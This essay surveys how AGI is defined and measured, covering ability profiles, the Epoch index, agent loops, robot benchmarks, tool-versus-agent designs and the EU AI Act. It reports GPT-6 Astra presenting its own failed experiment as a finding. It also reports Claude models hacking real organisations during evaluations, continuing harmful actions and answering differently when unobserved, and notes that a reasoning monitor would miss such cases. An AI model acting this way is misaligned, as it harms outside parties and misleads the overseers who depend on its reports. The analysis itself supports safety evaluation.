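Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from AI as a tool, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as an independent agent. A more capable system makes the higher steps possible, but people still choose how to use it. Someone could consult a Virtuoso system about a single paragraph and let a Competent one run their email unsupervised. Brooks made autonomy part of what he was defining, as did Franklin and Graesser. Keeping it separate is better for judging risk, because a system can become more dangerous when its owner gives it more freedom, even if its abilities stay the same.

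The framework doesn't specify which tasks to test. A follow-on paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), argues that existing tests cover too little of human cognition and lack sound comparisons with people. It proposes a list of the cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. Another group had used the same approach a few months earlier.

### Ten abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To specify what that involves, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human abilities behind most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists built it by giving people many different tests and grouping the tests on which the same people tend to do well. The model has the general factor *g*, which McCarthy had mentioned in 1983, at the top, broad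 abilities such as reasoning below it, and more than eighty narrow abilities below those. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a standard version has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, including touch and smell, and drew their ten from the rest.

Each ability counts for 10 per cent of a total score, and 100 per cent means AGI.

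| Ability | An example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
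| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; don't invent facts | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Recognise a shape after turning it | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The profile is more informative than the total. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination nobody would expect in a healthy adult. This combination also shows a weakness of borrowing a human model. The theory groups abilities that correlate in people, but they may correlate quite differently in a machine, as in McCarthy's example of repeating digits.

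Equal weighting is also only one of many options, as Hendrycks and colleagues admit. If memory storage counted for 30 per cent and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70, GPT-5's total would fall from 57 to 44. GPT-5 would get zero if evaluators multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, on the theory that a mind is only as good as its weakest part.

Evaluators mark the tasks by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes the definition harder to cheat than a fixed set of questions, but two careful people can give the same model different scores. That may be one reason why the 2025 figures are still in use. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, takes its scores from the original table, although several generations of models have appeared since. Those newer models would surely score well above 57 per cent, by a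 margin that depends mostly on memory, vision and speed.

### Schank's demand again

Schank would have liked the zero for memory storage more than any other part of this definition. His story program did the same work on the third reading as on the first because it retained nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues test for the same fault by asking a model to recall the ending of a draft novel it read the day before, or to follow a formatting rule that its user explained earlier in the week. They say models that can't do this suffer from "amnesia", since users have to explain everything again in each conversation.

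Developers work around the problem by letting a model take in enough text at once to hold a whole project in its working memory, or by letting it search a store of documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call such methods "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area hides a weakness in another. They think long contexts will fail on work that builds up over days or weeks. They would prefer to give the model a part that keeps adjusting itself based on experience, which is close to what Schank asked for in 1983.

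But their tests are less demanding than Schank's standard. Most of them check whether a model can recall or repeat what it encountered earlier, while Schank wanted a program to correct the rules behind its failed predictions. A model that kept good records could pass most of the memory tests and keep making the same mistakes. A test by the research group Epoch AI is closer to what Schank wanted. It uses a complex board game to see whether models improve with repeated attempts, and in July 2026 *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that they struggled to learn from experience. Two months later Astra was learning ARC's games faster than people. But those games are short and follow fixed rules, and Astra's success depended on a harness that preserved its reasoning, which Hendrycks and colleagues might well call another contortion.

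Learning counts for a tenth of the total score, the same as hearing, so a system could reach 90 per cent without it. Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that a high total could hide such a gap, and recommended that evaluators report the whole profile. But AGI requires 100 per cent, which makes learning indispensable, as Schank believed it was to intelligence.

### One index and one office

The Epoch Capabilities Index instead combines many tests into one number. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, it uses item response theory, a method examiners use to compare candidates who took different exams. The index estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. A model's expected score rises as its ability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. The index can therefore compare two models that never took the same test, by using other models that share tests with both,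 and it keeps working after the leading models have solved the older tests.

An overall score can hide differences in specific skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering alone, Fable leads by 167 to 164. Someone choosing a model to write programs would do better to ignore the overall ranking.

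In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of the index. That month, Hong gave both models and four others tasks from Epoch's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Graders marked the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six fully met the standard on any task.

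Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that, in an earlier round of the study, the best models of October satisfied 65 per cent of the points on the graders' lists. That doesn't put them 65 per cent of the way to doing the job, because the points they satisfied may have been the easy ones, and an editor would still have sent back every piece of work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. In another, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart.

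Those failures may explain why the two measures disagree. Most benchmarks have answers that a computer can check, and the models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. They did worst on work that requires judging what matters, which few benchmarks cover. A tie on the index therefore mainly reflects performance on questions with clear answers.

The October round of the study had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, so one or two bad results could account for much of a 17-point gap. The researchers had also removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. If researchers remove tasks once a model can do them, a finding that no model can do any of the remaining tasks is partly a result of the study's design.

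Other tests of paid work give different results. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI system completes a freelance project, such as an animation or an architectural drawing, well enough for a client to accept it. The best system scored 2.5 per cent when the test came out, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) find the reverse of the ranking from Epoch's office, with GPT-6.2 Astra first. They chose fields where they expect frontier models to be most valuable, such as chip design, law and finance, and left out government and real estate.

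### Has AGI arrived?

Latent Space reported that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its co-founder Greg Brockman said that AGI was here. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had made a fuller case in 2023, arguing that the language models of the time were already general because a single program could discuss almost any subject, in many languages, and take on tasks that nobody had trained it for. On their view, language models are like the first general-purpose electronic computers, which were slow and unreliable but already general. Later improvements only made those computers better.

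The results of 2026 make that case much stronger. The leading models now win nearly all of the games that ARC Prize designed to be new to them, whereas sceptics used to reply that models recombine what they have read and fail on anything new. The same models also write software, answer questions about law and solve problems in mathematics, so their success can't be put down to narrow specialisation like Deep Blue's.

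The best reply accepts all of this and points to how AI performs over a whole piece of work. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. That already excludes physical work, dealing with people and most actual jobs. Mollick used Fable 5.2 before its release and judged it "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because many tasks still contain parts at which it falls well behind people. These gaps are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. In Astra's misread experiment, for example, every step looked competent but the conclusion was wrong. ARC Prize, which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, doesn't claim that Astra qualifies either. Its games have fixed rules and definite endings, which most real-world tasks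 lack.

Part of this dispute is about what "general intelligence" means. If generality means breadth, the leading models have it, and calling them "narrow" in late 2026 would stretch that word a long way. If AGI means a system that can replace an expert, they fall short. Epoch's results show that the models aren't ready to be employees of a specialist research group, but they are weaker evidence against general intelligence than they look, because most well-educated adults would also fall short of that group's standard. Long-term memory is the better objection, since every healthy adult can learn something on Monday and use it on Friday. Whether that objection still applies is a factual question, which researchers could answer by repeating the 2025 tests on current models.

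### Whose tasks count

In *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart argue that people define AGI differently because they value different things. They call intelligence a *thick concept*, one that both describes and evaluates, like "health". Calling behaviour intelligent partly means saying that it is good of its kind, so anyone who defines intelligence has to decide which behaviour is worth having. They think people often present these decisions as technical.

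Several of their examples concern money. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "economically valuable work", which treats unpaid work, such as caring for a relative, as less important. Companies have since written economic definitions into contracts. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed testing whether an AI system can turn $100,000 into $1 million within months. Other choices concern the body. The Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested testing whether a machine can walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee, which no system in the ARC table could do without a robot. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call it "mysterious" that *Levels of AGI* leaves out physical tasks, since they are no harder to check than mental ones.

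These criticisms apply most strongly to definitions that claim to be neutral. Morris and colleagues said they wanted a common language for measuring progress, but they also made a value judgement, possibly a good one, when they insisted that the tasks should reflect what people value beyond economic worth, even where that is hard to measure.

The argument also applies to the definition that Hendrycks and colleagues published a year later. They said they left out physical skills because they wanted to measure the mind and not its sensors and limbs. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would answer that ranking the mental above the physical is itself a value judgement. They also doubt the science behind *g*. People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, and a single underlying cause could explain this, but so could many other things.

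They are right that someone has to choose the tasks and the weights, and that the choice can decide which model comes first, as Epoch's office and GDPx show. But the results can still be factual. Whether GPT-5 could recall an address from earlier in the day is a fact, however much people disagree about what it is worth. Some choices also have more to do with prediction than with values. Evaluators who want to know whether AI will speed up AI research should test it on AI research, regardless of how much they value caring for relatives. Evaluators should therefore say what a measure is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues go further and want the people whom AI affects to help decide what it should be good at.

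### What an evaluator would look for, and miss

An evaluator who relied on only one of these measures would examine a new model in a particular way.

| Measure | The evaluator would look for | The evaluator could miss |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | Fast learning in unfamiliar puzzles and games | Expert knowledge, open-ended work, lasting memory |
| *Levels of AGI* | The range of tasks done as well as skilled people do them | Serious weaknesses outside "most" tasks |
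| *A Definition of AGI* | Gaps in a human profile of abilities | Abilities that people don't have, and physical skill |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Overall progress from model to model | Different strengths behind equal totals |
| Epoch's work study | Work good enough to use without correction | Abilities that the office never needs |

The tests and definitions in the table hardly cover goals, so they leave Schank's intentionality largely untested. A model playing ARC-AGI-3 only has to work out the goal that the game's designer set. Planning counts for 1 per cent of the score in the 2025 definition, and no task tests whether a model pursues goals of its own. *Levels of AGI* comes closest to covering this with its scale of autonomy, but that scale describes how people use a system.

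All five measures can also miss dangerous abilities because those abilities may be narrow. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. One could engineer a virus capable of causing a pandemic, and another could carry out complex cyberattacks on power grids or banks. Neither would need to recognize rhymes, mentally rotate shapes or remember what it did days earlier.

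## Language-model agents and robots, 2023 to 2026

A language model by itself takes in text, and often pictures, writes more text and stops, so it can't attack a power grid. Since 2023, developers have turned such models into agents by putting them in a loop with tools, a memory and feedback from the tools.

Suppose someone asks an agent to find out why a web shop charges some customers twice. The harness, the software around the model, sends it the request and a list of tools, such as commands for reading a file or running a program. The model replies with a command written as text, perhaps to read the payment code. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the record of the job and sends the whole record back. The model might then reply with a command to run a test payment. This continues until the model writes an answer instead of a command, or the job reaches a limit on time or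 money. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long job it also saves notes in files and rereads them later.

Language-model agents that control robots rely heavily on feedback and memory. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated robot test from October 2026 in which researchers removed parts of the system one at a time. Without a report of how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell only from 90 to 80 per cent, but the average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6 and the average time from 32 minutes to 58. Without a record of its earlier steps, GPT-6 Astra could put a block in a box in only two of four layouts, instead of all four. Both times it failed, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same attempt to place it. Four layouts is a tiny sample, but we would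 expect an agent to fail this way if it doesn't know what it has already tried.

Etzioni's softbots worked in a similar loop in the 1990s, but their programmers had to write a formal description of every command. A language model has learned from its training what thousands of commands do. Its loop also makes it situated in Brooks's sense without giving it a body. A coding agent can read a file again instead of trusting an old description of it, which is what Brooks meant by using the world as its own best model. It has a purpose, and when a command fails, it can read the error message and try something else. The loop helps less with Brooks's other two requirements, timely response and switching between goals. The model can't respond until its next turn, which is soon enough for editing a file but can be too late for avoiding a person crossing the road.

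### Agency on four scales

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel rate agents from 0 to 5 on each of four properties. *Autonomy* is how much an agent can do without anyone directing or checking it, whereas the autonomy scale in *Levels of AGI* describes how people choose to use a system. *Efficacy* combines how much an agent can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter. For example, limited control over physical objects scores 3, the same as moderate control that works only through people. *Goal complexity* ranges from one goal the agent can pursue directly, to goals it must split into many parts and balance, to goals it sets for itself. *Generality* is the range of tasks the agent can handle.

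| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo plays Go better than any human, but its efficacy is only 1 because its moves affect only the game. The Waymo car has more autonomy and efficacy than Claude, although Claude can do many more kinds of work. The scores also describe a whole system, not just the model inside it. Giving a model access to a browser and a bank account raises its efficacy without making it more intelligent.

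Goal complexity and generality are harder to separate from intelligence than autonomy and efficacy are. Splitting a goal into parts and balancing them requires the flexible planning that Schank included under intentionality, and breadth is most of what people mean by "general" in AGI. Autonomy and efficacy are therefore the more useful additions to an intelligence test.

People can give an agent a lot of autonomy whether or not its judgement is good. R&D World reports on a study in which AI agents did research on their own for six days with budgets of $3,000. They read the literature, wrote code, ran experiments and produced papers. But they repeatedly pursued weak hypotheses and struggled to use reviewers' comments, and the reviewers rejected their papers. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think full autonomy is undesirable unless an agent's goals are reliable, its abilities are limited and its effects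 stay contained.

### Brooks on language models and hands

Brooks has kept a public record of his predictions since 2018, when he predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023 and that somebody had already published the key paper. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) counts this as a success, though he admits he had no idea it would be language models. He thinks such a model produces something that sounds like an answer, which is different from an accurate answer. ChatGPT once gave him detailed instructions for using parts of Apple's software that turned out not to exist. He expects the useful products to come from companies that constrain their models with other mechanisms, and he credits coding assistants with real progress in a "narrow" field.

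That criticism was fair to the models of 2023 but is much less fair to those of late 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model has helped solve long-open problems in mathematics and scores 98 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Brooks's complaint about memory has held up better. He wrote, and Schank would have agreed, that a language model would need a way to remember particular events, and probably continuous updating of the model itself, before it could carry on a long-term conversation.

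Brooks's main argument is still about bodies, and it depends on the distinction between situatedness and embodiment that he drew in 1991. He now illustrates it with four cases:

- A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers is neither situated nor embodied.
- A robot that someone throws into the air, and that moves its limbs to stop itself spinning, is embodied but not situated, because it responds to its own motion and nothing else.
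- A talking robot face that reacts to people's words and expressions is situated but hardly embodied.
- A warehouse robot that avoids people, and yields to a light push from anyone who grabs its handle, is both.

He thinks companies that train humanoid robots are ignoring forces and inertia, which reduces the robots to "just apps with legs and arms".

Brooks's main example is hands. In September 2025, he argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that no amount of money spent on current training methods would make humanoids dexterous. According to a summary in Robotics & Automation News (2025), speech recognition, image labelling and language models all succeeded because engineers had first built a suitable way to structure the data. Companies that train robots on videos of people have nothing like this for touch, and video doesn't record the forces that a person's fingertips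 feel. Brooks predicts that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. He makes an exception for suction grippers, whose cups bend to fit whatever they touch. The robot only has to choose where to place the cup, so pictures may be enough to train it.

This claim is much narrower than Brooks's physical grounding hypothesis of 1990, that an intelligent system must get all its knowledge through physical sensors. Language models learned mostly from text and pictures that people had made, and they now write software and help prove theorems. Brooks could reply that this isn't intelligence, but if no achievement without a body can count, his hypothesis is no longer the empirical claim he said it was. His claim about hands can still be tested, and there is now quite a lot of evidence on it.

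### A factory and a simulated humanoid

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) calls it the company's most capable model of this kind. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a trial on working production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, where a humanoid called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed. Another model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, and together they succeeded 96 per cent of the time.

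DeepMind didn't disclose how many attempts this covers, how long they took or how fast the line was moving. On a hypothetical line that needs 500 brackets an hour, a 4 per cent failure rate would mean 20 mistakes an hour for somebody to correct. Still, sorting parts for a car factory is practical work, and ten months earlier Brooks had written that humanoid companies' robots had not demonstrated any.

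It is also fairly easy work for a hand. On harder tasks, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports large but uneven gains over the earlier model. The success rate rose from 0 to 93 per cent for closing a toolbox lid, from 29 to 75 for moving a hanging mug to a table, and from 0 to 52 for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the previous version, with one type of hand, could unscrew a light bulb 92 per cent of the time but screw one in only 36 per cent. Screwing a bulb in requires lining up the thread and feeling whether it has caught, so Brooks's argument about touch would predict a gap like this, although the cause could be something else.

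Gemini Robotics 2.5 was built for robots, whereas Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) measures how well general language models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. A model gets five practice episodes for each of ten tasks. It then attempts each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, keeping only the notes and code it has written. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

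Success varied sharply by task. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part from a conveyor onto a cart, and every model walked to its goal every time. Those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes, which leaves 21 out of 60 for the other six. No model got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models left a total of five dishes in the rack. Clothes change shape when a robot grips them and dishes have to slot in among prongs, so Brooks would also expect failures roughly here. But the robot and its surroundings were simulated, and a simulator leaves out some of the mess that Brooks wanted real robots to face.

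Speed is a serious problem when language models control real robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks robot-control systems across many benchmarks, and in November language models took first and second place, ahead of every system designed only for robots. On one set of real-robot tests, however, the best language model fully completed only one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each success took about 30 minutes and cost about $115. Playground calculates that if progress continues at its pace since September, the completion rate will reach nine in ten within a year, with each success taking about three minutes and costing about $12. Three months is a short basis for that forecast, and at the slower pace of the past two years the rate would reach only about a quarter.

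These results don't show that general intelligence transfers to a body automatically. Playground found that most language models control robots about as well as their coding scores predict, but GPT-6.2 Astra does far better. Its odds of outscoring a rival are about nine times what its coding scores would suggest. Playground suspects that developers are now training their models specifically for robots, though public results can't confirm it. If so, models learn something from practice with real or simulated bodies that they don't learn from text and code.

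How well a language model controls a robot also depends on how the two are connected. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that language models mostly fail when they control the joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that has already learned to move the robot. This arrangement is a lot like Brooks's layers, except that it has a reasoning system on top, which Brooks said he had no plan to add.

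Brooks considers ordinary homes the real test, and none of this evidence comes from them. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he wrote in mid-2026 that no laboratory had shown a robot that could navigate almost any American home, with its steps and clutter. He dismissed the videos as "humanoid theater" filmed on sets with wide walkways and no people. One of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, so he knows how hard homes are for robots. He still expects no AI system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse before 2030, and no robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048.

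### Scoring one agent

Astra has a long enough record to score against both Schank's features and Brooks's requirements. The evidence in this table comes from GPT-6 Astra and its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, running in various harnesses. The evidence covers learning, which Schank treated as a separate requirement.

| Condition | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Best of four models at following instructions in RoboColiseum | Met |
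| Internal knowledge | Keeps track of its unfinished plans, but presented its own faulty experiment as a finding | Too vague to decide |
| World knowledge | Wide knowledge, including advanced mathematics; weaker on how to handle objects | Mostly met |
| Intentionality | Works out the aim of an unfamiliar game and revises its plans | Flexible planning met; "knowing what it wants" too vague |
| Creativity | Invents its own notation and tools; helped solve open problems in mathematics | Met |
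| Learning | Improves during a task and saves notes and code, but the model stays the same | Depends on what counts as the program |
| Timely response | Quick enough for most computer work; language models can take half an hour over a robot task | Met without a body, not with one |
| Robustness | Copes with new rooms and lighting; does worse with poor images or no history | Partly met |
| Several goals | Robot and game tests set one task at a time | Hardly tested |
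| Purpose | Does work that people ask for | Met, but very easily |

Creativity is one of the criteria with clearer evidence. ARC Prize found that while playing its games, Astra devised its own compact algebraic notation to record objects, positions and rules. This goes well beyond finding a new route to food, which Schank and Owens's standard counts as creative. The evidence on world knowledge is more mixed, because a model can recognise an object without knowing how to use it. In RoboColiseum, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it so awkwardly that it couldn't lift it until the researchers told it to hold the handles.

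Whether Astra has internal knowledge depends on which of Schank's wordings we use. The 1987 version is about not starting a problem one can't finish. An evaluator could test this by giving Astra jobs with an essential fact missing and counting how often it notices in time. In the magazine article's version, a being must "know that they know" something, and it is hard to say what Astra would have to do to pass or fail.

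Intentionality has a similar problem. Astra is good at choosing and changing plans, which Schank and Owens considered the most important part of intentionality. But it gets its goals from its users and switches goals when asked. People do this at work too, but they also want things when nobody has given them a task. These tests always supply a task, so they can't show whether Astra would want anything without one.

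Whether Astra meets the learning criterion depends on what counts as the program. If the program is only the model, Astra fails, because using it doesn't change the weights it learned in training. If the program includes the files where the agent keeps its notes, Astra passes, at least in a small way. Given Schank's story three times, it could recognise the story on the second reading if it had made a note of the first and looked it up. That seems enough to answer his complaint about boredom, but not to satisfy his theory that understanding a story changes the structures that interpret the next one.

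Brooks's requirement of a purpose has the opposite fault, since almost anything useful meets it, including a thermostat. His demand for several goals is clear enough but would need testing, for example by interrupting an agent during a long job with a more urgent one and checking whether it returns to the first. Overall, Astra does well on Schank's list and unevenly on Brooks's, whereas a cockroach would do the reverse.

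### When the test was real

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic found that four of its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during tests of their hacking skills, a kind of failure that few intelligence tests would reveal. Anthropic had asked the models to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional company's computers. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but because of a mistake in the setup, they did.

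In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed three incidents. The company treated them mainly as operational failures because the models had written that they believed everything was simulated. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and changed its explanation. It said it should have avoided strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

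The models misjudged their situation in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one, and almost never questioned this. When researchers reran parts of the job with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped when it finally realised its mistake, but in most reruns it carried on.

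Anthropic worries most about the case of Claude Mythos 5. The model put harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Throughout, the model wrote that it was in a simulation. But when researchers showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, without the history of the job, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. When the researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

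Anthropic calls the two faults *biased reasoning* and *recklessness*. Biased reasoning is a failure of intelligence by McCarthy's 1983 definition, under which an intelligent entity should be good at understanding the situation where it must act. The copies show that the model could understand the situation. Pursuing the task, or the long history that came with it, apparently distorted its reading of the evidence. A test made of separate questions would miss this, because the model answers such questions well.

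Other facts about these incidents matter under an agency criterion, such as that each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours without human involvement between steps. The setup mistake also raised the models' efficacy by moving them from a simulated environment to a real one. The models themselves had not changed, so an evaluator who looked only at capability would have found no difference.

The incidents also show a gap in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, which divides environments into simulated ones, physical ones and those where an agent can affect the world only through people. The Claude models damaged real systems without a body or anyone's help. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel noted that Claude 3.5 could act more directly through other software, but real computer systems probably need their own category.

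Anthropic found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they were doing. They resemble Weld and Etzioni's file-deleting softbot in this respect, and Schank's test of wanting things for oneself would have given no warning of either. His test of self-knowledge is no better, because it relies partly on asking questions. When researchers questioned Mythos 5 afterwards, it admitted possible harm more readily if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Studies of its internal activity weakly suggested that it was sometimes less certain than it said.

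In a simulated version of the misconfigured test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, were still willing to do so roughly 30 per cent of the time. The mistake in the setup cannot explain all of this behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

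### Intelligence without agency

If the danger comes from acting, developers could build systems that only answer questions. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed something like this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of a research group that worked on AI risk. Karnofsky distinguished a *tool* from an *agent*. Both work out which action would best serve some purpose. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it, with the reasoning and the alternatives, and leaves the decision to the user. Google Maps is a tool because it finds the fastest route but doesn't drive the car.

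Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the group, replied a few weeks later that the comparison with maps makes the problem look too easy. A driver knows what a good route is and can easily see if a route leads into a lake. A plan for curing a disease might have thousands of steps and side effects that no reader would spot. The tool would have to choose which of an enormous number of plans to show, and decide which consequences the user would want to hear about. If it chose badly, a person who carried out the plan could do as much harm as a machine.

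Yoshua Bengio and colleagues gave the idea a more careful design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their *Scientist AI* is meant to explain the world without trying to change it. One part proposes theories that could account for the data and judges how probable each is. Another answers questions by combining the theories. In a made-up case, it has to estimate the chance that a new drug will damage a patient's liver. It gives a probability of 0.6 to the theory that the drug is harmful, which would make the risk 20 per cent, and 0.4 to the theory that the patients in the trial were already ill, which would make the risk 2 per cent. Its answer is 0.6 × 20 plus 0.4 × 2, or 12.8 per cent. A system that used only the likelier theory would answer 20 per cent and leave out the uncertainty about which theory is right.

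Bengio and colleagues want to train the system so that each question has one correct answer, the probability that follows from the data. The system would then have no freedom to choose an answer for its effects. They suggest using it for scientific research and as a guardrail for agents. The guardrail would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes serious harm and block the action if that probability was too high.

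The Claude incidents offer some support for a separate judge, since copies of Mythos 5 that weren't pursuing the task interpreted the evidence better. But a monitor Anthropic tested, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. A guardrail would have to treat an agent's statements as evidence about the agent and check facts about the world independently.

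The more serious objection is that a useful predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A company could ask Scientist AI which of several emails is most likely to win a customer, send that email, report the reply to Scientist AI and ask again. This is the same loop as in the example of the double-charging web shop, with a forecaster in place of the language model. Developers have already turned predictors into agents this way: the first large language models only predicted the next word of a text, before developers added tools and then trained them to succeed at tasks.

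There would be good commercial reasons to do it again. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that businesses that let their software act will outcompete those that require a person to approve every step, especially where speed matters, as in share trading. Branwen also thought agents would be better at answering questions, because they can choose what to look up, which experiment to run and when to stop. A Scientist AI would give up some of that advantage if it only waited for data, and would already be acting if it ordered its own experiments.

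The design still has uses despite these pressures. A hospital or a regulator might well prefer a forecaster that has no stake in what happens next, and a guardrail only has to answer one kind of question. But training the predictor to state probabilities accurately doesn't stop a customer from connecting it to an email account. The predictor's owner, or someone with authority over the owner, would have to forbid that.

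## Definitions in laws, contracts and company safety rules, 2018 to 2026

Anyone who forbids a kind of machine has to define it in terms an official can apply. A philosopher can leave hard cases open, but a company needs to know before it sells a product whether it will be fined. Lawmakers and companies have tried defining AI by how it works, how much computing went into it, how much money it could earn, or what harm it could help someone do.

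### An AI system in European law

The European Union's AI Act applies to "AI systems". Its definition follows, almost word for word, the one revised in 2023 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, for explicit or implicit objectives, infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. A separate sentence adds that AI systems vary in their autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment. EU lawmakers moved autonomy and adaptiveness into the definition itself, which raised the question of whether a system must have them.

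The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the EU's legal definition, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle its meaning. The guidelines require a system to have some autonomy, but very little. A system has enough autonomy if it produces an output that nobody controls by hand or specifies exactly, even if a person has to type in the input.

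Under the Act, a system "may" be adaptive, meaning that its behaviour changes through use, but it does not have to be. European law therefore does not require Schank's main demand. A system's objectives can be implicit, meaning that people may deduce them from what it does. Herbert, the robot that collected soda cans without representing any goal, would easily meet this condition.

Inference is the part of the definition that excludes some software. The Commission applies it mainly to the way developers build a system. To qualify, a system must be built with techniques that let it learn from data or reason from knowledge that experts have encoded. Software that only carries out fixed rules written by people doesn't infer in this sense.

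The table applies the clauses to three machines.

| Clause | Ordinary thermostat | Shannon's chess program | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some autonomy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adapts after release (optional) | No | No | Only through its saved notes |
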